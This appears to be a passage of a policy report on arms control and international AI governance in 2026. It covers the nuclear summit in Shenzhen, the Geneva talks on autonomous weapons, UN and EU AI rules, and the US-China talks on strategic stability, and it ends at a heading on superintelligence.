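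On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also agreed to discuss how to lower nuclear dangers and keep more countries from getting the bomb, but they set no limits on weapons and no timetable for talks. Trump and Xi separately reached an understanding on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin admitted the three leaders' declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

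The declaration adds little to what these governments had already promised. Together with Britain and France, they made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the five powers also committed then to the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and that they have held nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results.

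ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* is more hopeful and suggests that the United States, Russia and China could start by warning one another of missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two. It also suggests that China could set up a round-the-clock communications centre like those in the United States and Russia. On 11 September 2001 the Americans used theirs to assure Moscow that their military alert was not aimed at Russia.

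### Why China rejects equal limits

SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400, and their totals imply about 3,700 for the United States. An equal limit at China's current level would require Russia to give up about 86 percent of its warheads and the United States about 83 percent. An equal limit at the American level would let China expand its arsenal to about six times its current size. If all three cut by the same percentage, China would remain proportionally as far behind as it is now.

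China's government therefore wants the two largest arsenals to shrink first. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) assigns their owners "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said before the Shenzhen meeting that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. That cut would still leave the United States with about 1,700, nearly three times China's total. In his published remarks at Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat the demand that the larger arsenals shrink first, but it is too early to treat the omission as a change of policy.

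Numbers are only part of the objection. UTS (2025) cites the analyst Tong Zhao's view that Beijing wants Washington to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country could launch a nuclear attack without facing retaliation. The ABM Treaty gave Moscow something close to this, but Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield is meant to make the United States less vulnerable.

Washington has grounds for suspicion too. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. But SIPRI calculates that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

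China's smaller arsenal is a good reason for it to refuse equal limits on warheads but a poor reason to refuse advance notice of missile launches, which doesn't require equal arsenals. China might also find a limit easier to accept if it counted missiles and bombers instead of warheads. ECFR cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis's estimate that China would probably stay under New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher. The United States, Russia and China could all accept that number for now, although, as under SALT I, they could still put more warheads on each missile.

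### Five conditions and their exceptions

Arms agreements seem more likely to work when the rivals are few, share a fear, have roughly equal forces or an imbalance they can accept, limit things they can count, and have support at home. Each condition has at least one important exception.

Fear can lead rivals to negotiate, but they still have to agree on what each side will give up. Shared fear helped produce the hotline and the test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. But the atomic bomb was also terrifying in 1946, when Baruch's plan failed. In 1922 the naval powers worried at least as much about money as about war.

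Countries can reach an arms agreement without giving up similar amounts. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. It accepted this because the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could have hit Soviet targets within minutes, and because neither side kept any missiles of the types covered. Unequal deals are harder to defend at home. After SALT I, the US Congress asked that any future treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Japan accepted an unequal naval ratio in 1922 but rejected it twelve years later.

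An arms agreement can last without relying on countable objects. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted for more than fifty years without them because a captain can see when another ship breaks the rules. Limits on countable weapons can also shift competition instead of stopping it, as they did to cruisers in the 1920s and warheads in the 1970s. A right to inspect is not enough if nobody uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand "challenge inspections", but none has ever taken place.

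Most of the agreements in the table involved two main rivals. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that agreements are harder to hold together when more actors can get the technology and one violation encourages others. The main exception is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which almost every state has joined. It requires most members to forgo a weapon they were unlikely to build, and both superpowers wanted to keep it from spreading. North Korea still left, and SIPRI estimates that it may now have around 60 warheads. Having few members can also weaken an agreement, as happened with the INF Treaty, which did not limit China's missiles.

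Kennedy won support for the test ban partly by promising his generals an active programme of underground tests. SALT II, a 1979 treaty, never won the US Senate's approval, yet the two superpowers largely observed its limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. Governments can observe an agreement's limits without formal approval while restraint suits them, but their successors can then abandon them more easily.

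Arms agreements do not seem to require friendly relations. According to War on the Rocks, a common error in the debate is the belief that arms control is possible only in good times. Nixon signed the 1972 nuclear agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

### The agreements that nobody signed

These cases probably make arms control look easier than it is, because researchers mostly study agreements that governments were willing to sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states often keep treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway.

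An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose rivals consider 100 possible agreements, sign only the 20 easiest and keep 18 of them. Their compliance rate is 90 percent. If they would have kept only a quarter of the other 80, the rate for all 100 would be 38 percent. A limit on the best AI models would probably be one of the 80 harder agreements.

The table shows a similar pattern. The hotline, the test ban and the naval rules have lasted more than half a century, and they left the rivals' main forces almost untouched. All five agreements that limited major weapons and held for a time have ended, after five to 31 years.

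An agreement may have done a lot of good even if it later ended. The Nuclear Threat Initiative credits a series of treaties with helping to reduce the world's nuclear warheads from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today. The end of the Cold War made those cuts much easier, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to the treaties.

The evidence on verification is even narrower. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, but only two major ones in other areas of arms control since the Second World War. Much of the evidence on how to check a rival's compliance therefore comes from nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

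### What the nuclear analogy can teach about AI

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz argues that researchers can still borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, learn from failures and take ambitious proposals more seriously, despite the common objection that the two technologies are too different.

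Several of the warnings seem to apply to AI. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected Baruch's plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they expect similar rejection of AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. This is a serious problem for any American plan that would freeze the present gap with China. Toby Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the wartime bomb project that developers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI, in the hope that rivals will still be far behind.

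The nuclear practice of controlling physical inputs also applies to AI, at least in part. Advanced chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so governments could track them somewhat as they track uranium. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that focusing on chips could make an AI agreement no harder to verify than past nuclear agreements. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and there is no nuclear equivalent of a trained model that anyone can copy.

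A limit on chips could also fail the way SALT I's limit on launchers did. Suppose that each year developers halve the number of chips they need for a given ability. After three years, a country that kept to a fixed limit could build a model that would at the start have needed eight times as many chips. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly or also restrict what developers do with their chips.

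The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons is weaker commercially, since private companies lead in AI and nuclear weapons have no civilian use. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI's combined military and economic value gives states much stronger reasons to compete than in any earlier case of arms control. States gave up chemical and biological weapons more easily because those weapons were unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones.

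Boudreaux and colleagues think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a balance that the other accepts.

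AI has not had an event that changed governments' minds as Hiroshima did. Zaidi and Dafoe find that between 1944 and 1951, leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. An AI disaster might create a similar opportunity. The Baruch Plan failed despite that opportunity because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should disarm or submit to inspection first.

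## Shared rules for AI and what they leave out

More than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines existed by July 2026, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), which summarizes a report by a UN scientific panel. The panel found that they were fragmented, inconsistent, and rarely tested to see whether they work.

To limit great-power rivalry, a rule would have to cover the uses of AI that could shift the balance of power, such as cyberattacks, advice to leaders in a crisis, the search for hidden nuclear weapons, and the development of frontier models. It would also have to bind the great powers, let others check compliance, and keep up with the technology. The table applies these four tests to the main arrangements.

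| Arrangement | Does it cover strategic uses? | Does it bind the great powers? | Can anyone check? | Does it keep pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Attacks in war, but not the development of AI | Yes | Sometimes, after an attack | It applies to new weapons, but states dispute how |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Yes, in general terms | No; China and Russia have not joined | No | Easy to update because it is not law |
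| REAIM declaration (2026) | Yes, in general terms | No; neither the United States nor China signed | No | New text at each summit |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Only weapons that attack without further human action | Undecided | No agreed method | Two more years after more than a decade |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No, only civilian AI | No | They set no duties to check | Regular reports and meetings |
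| AI summits | Some dangers of advanced models | No | No | Roughly yearly |
| EU AI Act | No, it exempts defence and national security | Only their companies, when they sell in the EU | Yes, by regulators | Legislators took three years to pass it |
| Council of Europe convention | No, with similar exemptions | No; Washington has only signed, and China is outside | Members report to one another | Broad principles |
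| China's World AI Cooperation Organization | Mainly development and access | No; the United States is outside | No known method | Too new to judge |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Human control and AI incidents | Britain will seek support in the G20 | Britain wants independent checks | Planned for 2027 |

### The law of war

The law of armed conflict applies whether or not an army uses AI. It requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are already subject to this law, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out.

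The person who activates such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when or where. Suppose a weapon recognises 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. In an area with 10 military trucks and 500 civilian ones, it would attack nine or ten military trucks and about ten civilian ones. On a road with 10 military trucks and 20 civilian ones, it would probably hit no civilian trucks. The same weapon could be lawful in one place and unlawful in the other, so limits on where and for how long armies use it matter at least as much as its accuracy.

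The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restrict all others. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would mainly make an existing duty more precise. A ban on targeting people would go further, because the law now lets armies attack enemy soldiers with many weapons that can distinguish them from civilians.

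Outsiders can rarely check how an army uses AI. They can see a destroyed building, but usually cannot tell whether a person made the decision to strike or merely accepted the software's recommendation. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States is not a member but carries out its own reviews. Few governments publish the results of their reviews. The law of war also does not restrict most of the AI race, such as a navy developing AI to find submarines or a company training a frontier model.

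### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the US government proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not legally binding and gives no one the right to inspect.

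Its first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration dropped that sentence before it invited other governments to join in November 2023. But Biden and Xi agreed on the principle a year later.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both supported a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the following year, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, compared the problem to a prisoner's dilemma, saying that governments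 want responsible limits but fear accepting tighter restrictions than their adversaries.

A non-binding text would have done little to restrict the American and Chinese militaries, so the two governments' refusal is surprising if they thought it would have no effect. They may have feared that other states would later treat it as a standard, or they may have disliked the wording or the forum.

Votes at the UN show a similar reluctance. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 118 states voted in favour, nine voted against and 44 abstained. The nine included the United States, Russia, Britain and France, although all four have said in some form that humans will control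 decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution went further than those promises by covering whole command systems and presenting human control as an interim measure until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

On the same day, the United States and Russia also opposed a resolution on military AI that 167 states supported. The resolution's main practical step was to invite governments to informal discussions in Geneva.

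### Who wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons

The most developed talks on military AI take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States adopted this treaty in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none specifically addresses autonomous weapons.

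In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks, government experts agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons and on elements for a possible agreement. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries support the text. Reaching consensus required weakening the draft. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement for a human to check AI-identified targets before a strike.

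The following month the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea opposed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Four of the five opponents have nuclear weapons. A year earlier, the full Assembly had adopted a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). A large majority had therefore existed for some time without winning over the main opponents, and Assembly resolutions do not legally bind states to negotiate.

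The parties to the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty and wanted to finish within a year. About 100 states favoured new binding law.

Supporters of a treaty feared that autonomous weapons would soon be too common to control. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, also warns of unlawful killings for which nobody would be accountable. The UN human rights office worried that armed groups and criminals would get hold of weapons that target people. A treaty also appeals to smaller states because most of them could not win a race to build such weapons.

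### Who resisted, and why

Russia led the opposition. On the first day it blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that no other state supported the demand, yet the chair had to adjourn. According to RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation deliberately delayed the talks, while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept.

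The American government still opposed a binding treaty and instead proposed non-binding guidelines that would have taken five years to draft. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had recently warned against "quoting laws to men with swords", though his speech was not specifically about autonomous weapons. If Washington expects Russia or China to ignore a ban, it has reason to fear that the ban would restrain only law-abiding armies.

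Other critics of a treaty argued that existing law was enough. Several countries with advanced arms industries also wanted to avoid committing to a treaty, though reports differ on which ones. RBC-Ukraine lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists France and Germany among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Some of these governments may have been open to an eventual treaty but unwilling to commit to one in November.

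China and Iran said they were open to a new protocol, though China's statement may mean less than it seems. In a 2022 paper for the talks, China said one feature of an unacceptable weapon was that nobody could stop it once it had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban limited to those weapons would let China support a treaty and still build nearly everything it plans to.

Compliance would also be hard to check. A drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and an army might change one into the other with a software update. At the time of the conference, experts told the news agency DPA there was no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while activists and some diplomats said armies were already using them. If well-informed people disagree about whether these weapons are in use, a government cannot safely assume it would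 notice a violation.

This objection is stronger against a ban on building autonomous weapons than against rules on using them. Armies already accept limits on attacks near hospitals without inspecting one another's plans. A treaty could similarly limit the area a weapon searches or how long it stays active. Investigators could sometimes establish afterwards what happened, especially if the treaty required armies to keep records. Such a treaty could protect civilians during a war, even though it would not give either side confidence in the other beforehand.

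### What the Geneva conference decided

The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise that gives experts two years to develop an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties replaced the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it.

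The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. In 2023 the parties asked experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Now the experts must work on the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

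The consensus rule gives any of the convention's 128 parties a veto. If each party independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a proposal, all of them would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. Countries do not decide independently, but requiring unanimity clearly favours those that oppose regulation. Human Rights Watch (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations.

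Supporters have other ways to proceed. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. A majority of parties can then require the Secretary-General to call a conference, though opponents could still resist the text there. Willing states could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

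The United States, Russia and China never joined either of those bans. Production and trade in landmines still fell sharply after 1997, even among some states that didn't join. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia. A treaty without the great powers can change what many armies do, but it can also lose the members that feel most threatened by one of those powers.

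Even a successful treaty from the U.N. talks on killer robots would leave out most of the dangers that make the rivalry over AI distinctive, including software that advises a president, programs that break into power grids, and the training of more capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

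### Rules that stop where defence begins

The UN's newest work on AI deals with civilian uses. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from every region, and its task is to assess evidence rather than to regulate. It completed a preliminary report in three months, which is fast for a UN body, and published it on 1 July 2026. A full assessment is due in 2027.

The panel warned that if governments wait until scientists have enough evidence to understand the effects of advanced AI, it may be too late for effective safeguards, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. It also found that people lack reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems. A shared account of such dangers could help rivals recognise a common interest in avoiding them, but it does not oblige them to act.

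dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports the panel's estimates that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. An agreement among all other countries would cover only the remaining tenth of that computing power.

The panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly created this meeting to give every government an equal seat. Participants called for an inclusive system of AI governance but did not agree on any limits. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

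Many governments came to Geneva with capacity-building in mind rather than great-power war. In more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put it first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This is a reasonable priority for countries that cannot train or even test the models they use. But offers of models, chips and training also let the great powers compete for influence.

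China's ambassador, Jia Guide, told the Dialogue that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and that countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July. These nations and China are probably the 29 founding members of Beijing's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The organization may give poorer countries better access to AI, but it cannot restrain the United States while the United States stays out.

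Governments disagree about the UN's role. On 25 November a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft that would affirm the UN's place in discussions of non-military AI and support the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies, and the European Union said it would influence another UN process before proper discussion had begun. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Since governments are divided over a non-binding text on non-military AI, they are unlikely to agree soon on military limits in the same forum.

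A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in 2023, when Britain brought together 28 countries, including the United States and China, to discuss the dangers of frontier AI. They agreed to commission a scientific report. By the 2025 summit in Paris the subject had widened beyond these dangers, and the American and British governments refused to sign the final declaration. The summits have been better at keeping rivals involved when they required less of them. In New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and China both endorsed the declaration, but it was voluntary and dealt largely with sharing AI's benefits.

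The European Union's AI Act has much stronger enforcement. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess severe risks and report serious incidents to regulators. The European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. American and Chinese companies must comply if they want European customers, so the act covers some of the technology behind the rivalry even though it does not bind either government.

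The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company may therefore have to assess a model it sells to European businesses but not a version it supplies only to an army. Lawmaking is also slow. The Commission proposed the act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The act entered into force in August 2024.

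In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened for signature the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The United States signed it, but signing alone does not make a country a member of the treaty. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets members exempt activities that protect national security. Governments accepted binding rules partly because they had removed the subjects they were least willing to have regulated.

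On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so its membership suits the problem better than that of most existing arrangements. Whether the compact limits anything will depend on who carries out the checks and whether governments allow them on military projects.

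### Does agreement on words limit rivalry?

A study of policy documents gives some reason for optimism. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how University of Cambridge researchers analysed 1,041 documents, covering ten years, from international bodies including the UN, NATO, the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the G20. The researchers found that these bodies were adopting similar priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. They had expected to find the bodies split into opposing camps by competition between the United States and China.

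Regional organizations often pursue the same priorities differently. On transparency, for example, ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC relies on officials who review decisions and keep final authority. The African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov calls these methods functionally equivalent because they all let people examine, contest and correct what AI systems decide. Countries could therefore cooperate by accepting one another's safeguards without adopting identical laws.

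Shared rules for AI are useful for trade and public services, but they are much weaker evidence that rivalry can be managed, because a government can protect its citizens' data and still race to build better weapons. Turbov notes, for example, that NATO set up a board to apply ethical principles to AI while also acknowledging fierce competition with China. The board may make NATO's own AI more responsible, but it does not require NATO to build less of it.

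Turbov also argues that convergence will last because institutions reached similar priorities independently, without a bargain that a new government could abandon. But some of the agreement comes from copying. He points out that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 that later became a baseline for the G20. Without a bargain, nobody has had to give a rival anything in return, which helps explain why the priorities are so easy to share.

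Functional equivalence would be difficult to apply between armies. A European regulator can test whether Singapore's safeguards protect customers as well as European ones do. But to test whether Chinese commanders supervise their AI as closely as American commanders do, an American general would need to see systems that China wants to hide.

The Cambridge study examined stated priorities, so it cannot show whether agreed wording restrains anyone. To find that out, researchers would have to look for changes in behaviour, such as a government cancelling a weapon or publishing test results.

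### The case for soft rules

Defenders of non-binding rules can fairly reply that few binding ones are available. Governments can agree on a declaration in months and revise it when the technology changes. Repeated meetings give officials common terms and a habit of explaining their policies. A non-binding rule may also become part of binding law. European legislators, for example, based the AI Act's definition of AI largely on the OECD's non-binding definition.

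The Cold War offers a better example for rival armies. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which was not a treaty, the Soviet bloc and the West agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. In 1986 they strengthened the rules and allowed inspections on the ground. The following year, the Soviet Union accepted much more intrusive inspections in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev's rise probably mattered more than the Helsinki rules, but they gave both sides some practice at checking each other.

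Helsinki called for governments to do something that others could see by a fixed date. A promise to use military AI "responsibly" sets no visible action or deadline, so a government can keep it without changing anything, and others may not notice if the government breaks it. By this standard, disclosing AI incidents is one of the more promising parts of the planned Manchester Compact, provided that governments define which incidents count and how soon they must report them.

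Critics worry that soft rules can also take the place of stronger ones. A five-year effort to write guidelines on autonomous weapons would have let governments claim progress while armies bought the weapons. The REAIM summits partly support this criticism. The United States and China both supported the first text, but neither signed the third. If non-binding promises were leading towards firmer ones, both countries should have become more committed over time.

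A binding treaty might not have lasted longer, since the United States withdrew from both the ABM and INF treaties. Nonbinding rules are worth having when they produce regular, visible acts such as notices and reports. They are a poor substitute for limits when one side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating.

### One organisation or many

In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to oversee superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no single organisation could handle so many problems and competing interests. It predicts a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. Climate policy already works like this, through treaties, a scientific panel, funds and associations of cities and companies.

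Overlapping institutions can work on different problems at the same time and choose members to suit each one. A scientific panel benefits from having experts from every region, while a few capable states may find it easier to agree on military measures. Some of this work can begin without a treaty. The arrangements of 2026 fit the prediction well, and Russia's obstruction in Geneva did not stop the scientific panel or the AI summits.

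The same structure can also lead institutions to duplicate one another's work and leave gaps between them, and the Carnegie Endowment warns that dissatisfied states may look for a friendlier forum or create a rival one. The gap over defence is the most serious for great-power rivalry. European legislators left military AI to other bodies, and the UN panel and Dialogue deal with civilian uses. The remaining military forums have produced declarations without the great powers, or talks whose outcome may not be binding.

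Turbov expects a distributed system to be resilient because other paths stay open when politics blocks one. That resilience depends on whether different governments block different paths. If five forums each had an independent 30 percent chance of agreeing on a limit, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 83 percent. If the same governments could stop all five, and their willingness to agree was the only obstacle, the chance would still be 30 percent. On military AI, the United States and Russia have opposed proposals in both the General Assembly and the weapons convention, so adding another forum may help very little.

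A single world organisation would not solve this either, because the same governments would have to agree to create and obey it. It might reduce duplication and give inspectors a permanent base, but it could also let one veto block action on any subject. Smaller agreements among the states with the most capable AI are more practical. The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power covered by the UN panel's figures, so they could do much without waiting for 128 parties to agree. But other countries would have little say in rules that also affected their safety.

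## Mutual understanding between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials have been talking about AI since 2024, and their leaders have agreed on several statements about it. People often say such talks build mutual understanding, which can mean that one government knows the other's intentions, shares a vocabulary with it, or trusts it.

Knowing a rival's intentions means being able to predict fairly well what it wants and what it will do to get it. Two governments share a vocabulary when they use a word such as "incident" for the same events. A government trusts another when it is willing to leave itself exposed because it expects the other not to take advantage. Two governments can know each other's intentions and share a vocabulary without trust, just as chess players know exactly what their opponents want and agree on every rule but still defend their queens. Better understanding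 can even reduce trust if a government learns that its rival intends to overtake it.

Xi Jinping seems to expect different things from the AI talks than Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary who leads them for Washington. Financial Express' *US-China talks* quotes Xi as saying at the White House in September that continued dialogue could help the two countries understand each other better and "build up mutual trust". Bessent promised less in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

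The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also argues that the talks require mutual self-interest, not trust. That is probably right for a warning system, because a government would want to hear about a dangerous accident even from a rival it distrusts. But a promise to hold back a powerful model would need trust or a good way to check that the promise is being kept. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that experts from both governments start by regularly sharing research, and discuss limits on releasing models only after they have restored a minimum of trust.

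### Two meanings of strategic stability

The first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. American officials complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions on technology. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording is unusually clear because it names a single decision, and American and Chinese generals would probably agree on what counts as making that decision.

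Trump and Xi used much broader language at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. The White House announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity" in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In nuclear strategy, strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for an advantage.

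Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts of the summit. In Washington, "strategic stability" often means reducing risks between rivals. Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi gave it a broader meaning that included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests." Taiwan is central to those interests, and Xi warned at the summit that mishandling it could lead to conflict. The White House fact sheet did not mention Taiwan.

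Liu calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because each government could present the phrase as a success. The ambiguity could be much less useful in a crisis. If the United States sold Taiwan a large package of weapons, American officials might see no connection with strategic stability, while Chinese officials might regard the sale as a breach. Each government would then accuse the other of breaking its word, perhaps sincerely.

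By September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026) and the White House both described the relationship as based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a Chinese state media supplement in the Los Angeles Times, Wang Yi said that respect includes respect for the other side's core interests and that fairness means neither side seeks an absolute advantage.

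American officials have not accepted those definitions. In early December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said the United States sought strategic stability and was not trying to strangle China, but he insisted on "a favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. Colby and Wang probably understand each other's aims quite well, but they use the same phrase for different aims, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of a shared vocabulary.

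### Artificial intelligence or "super intelligence"

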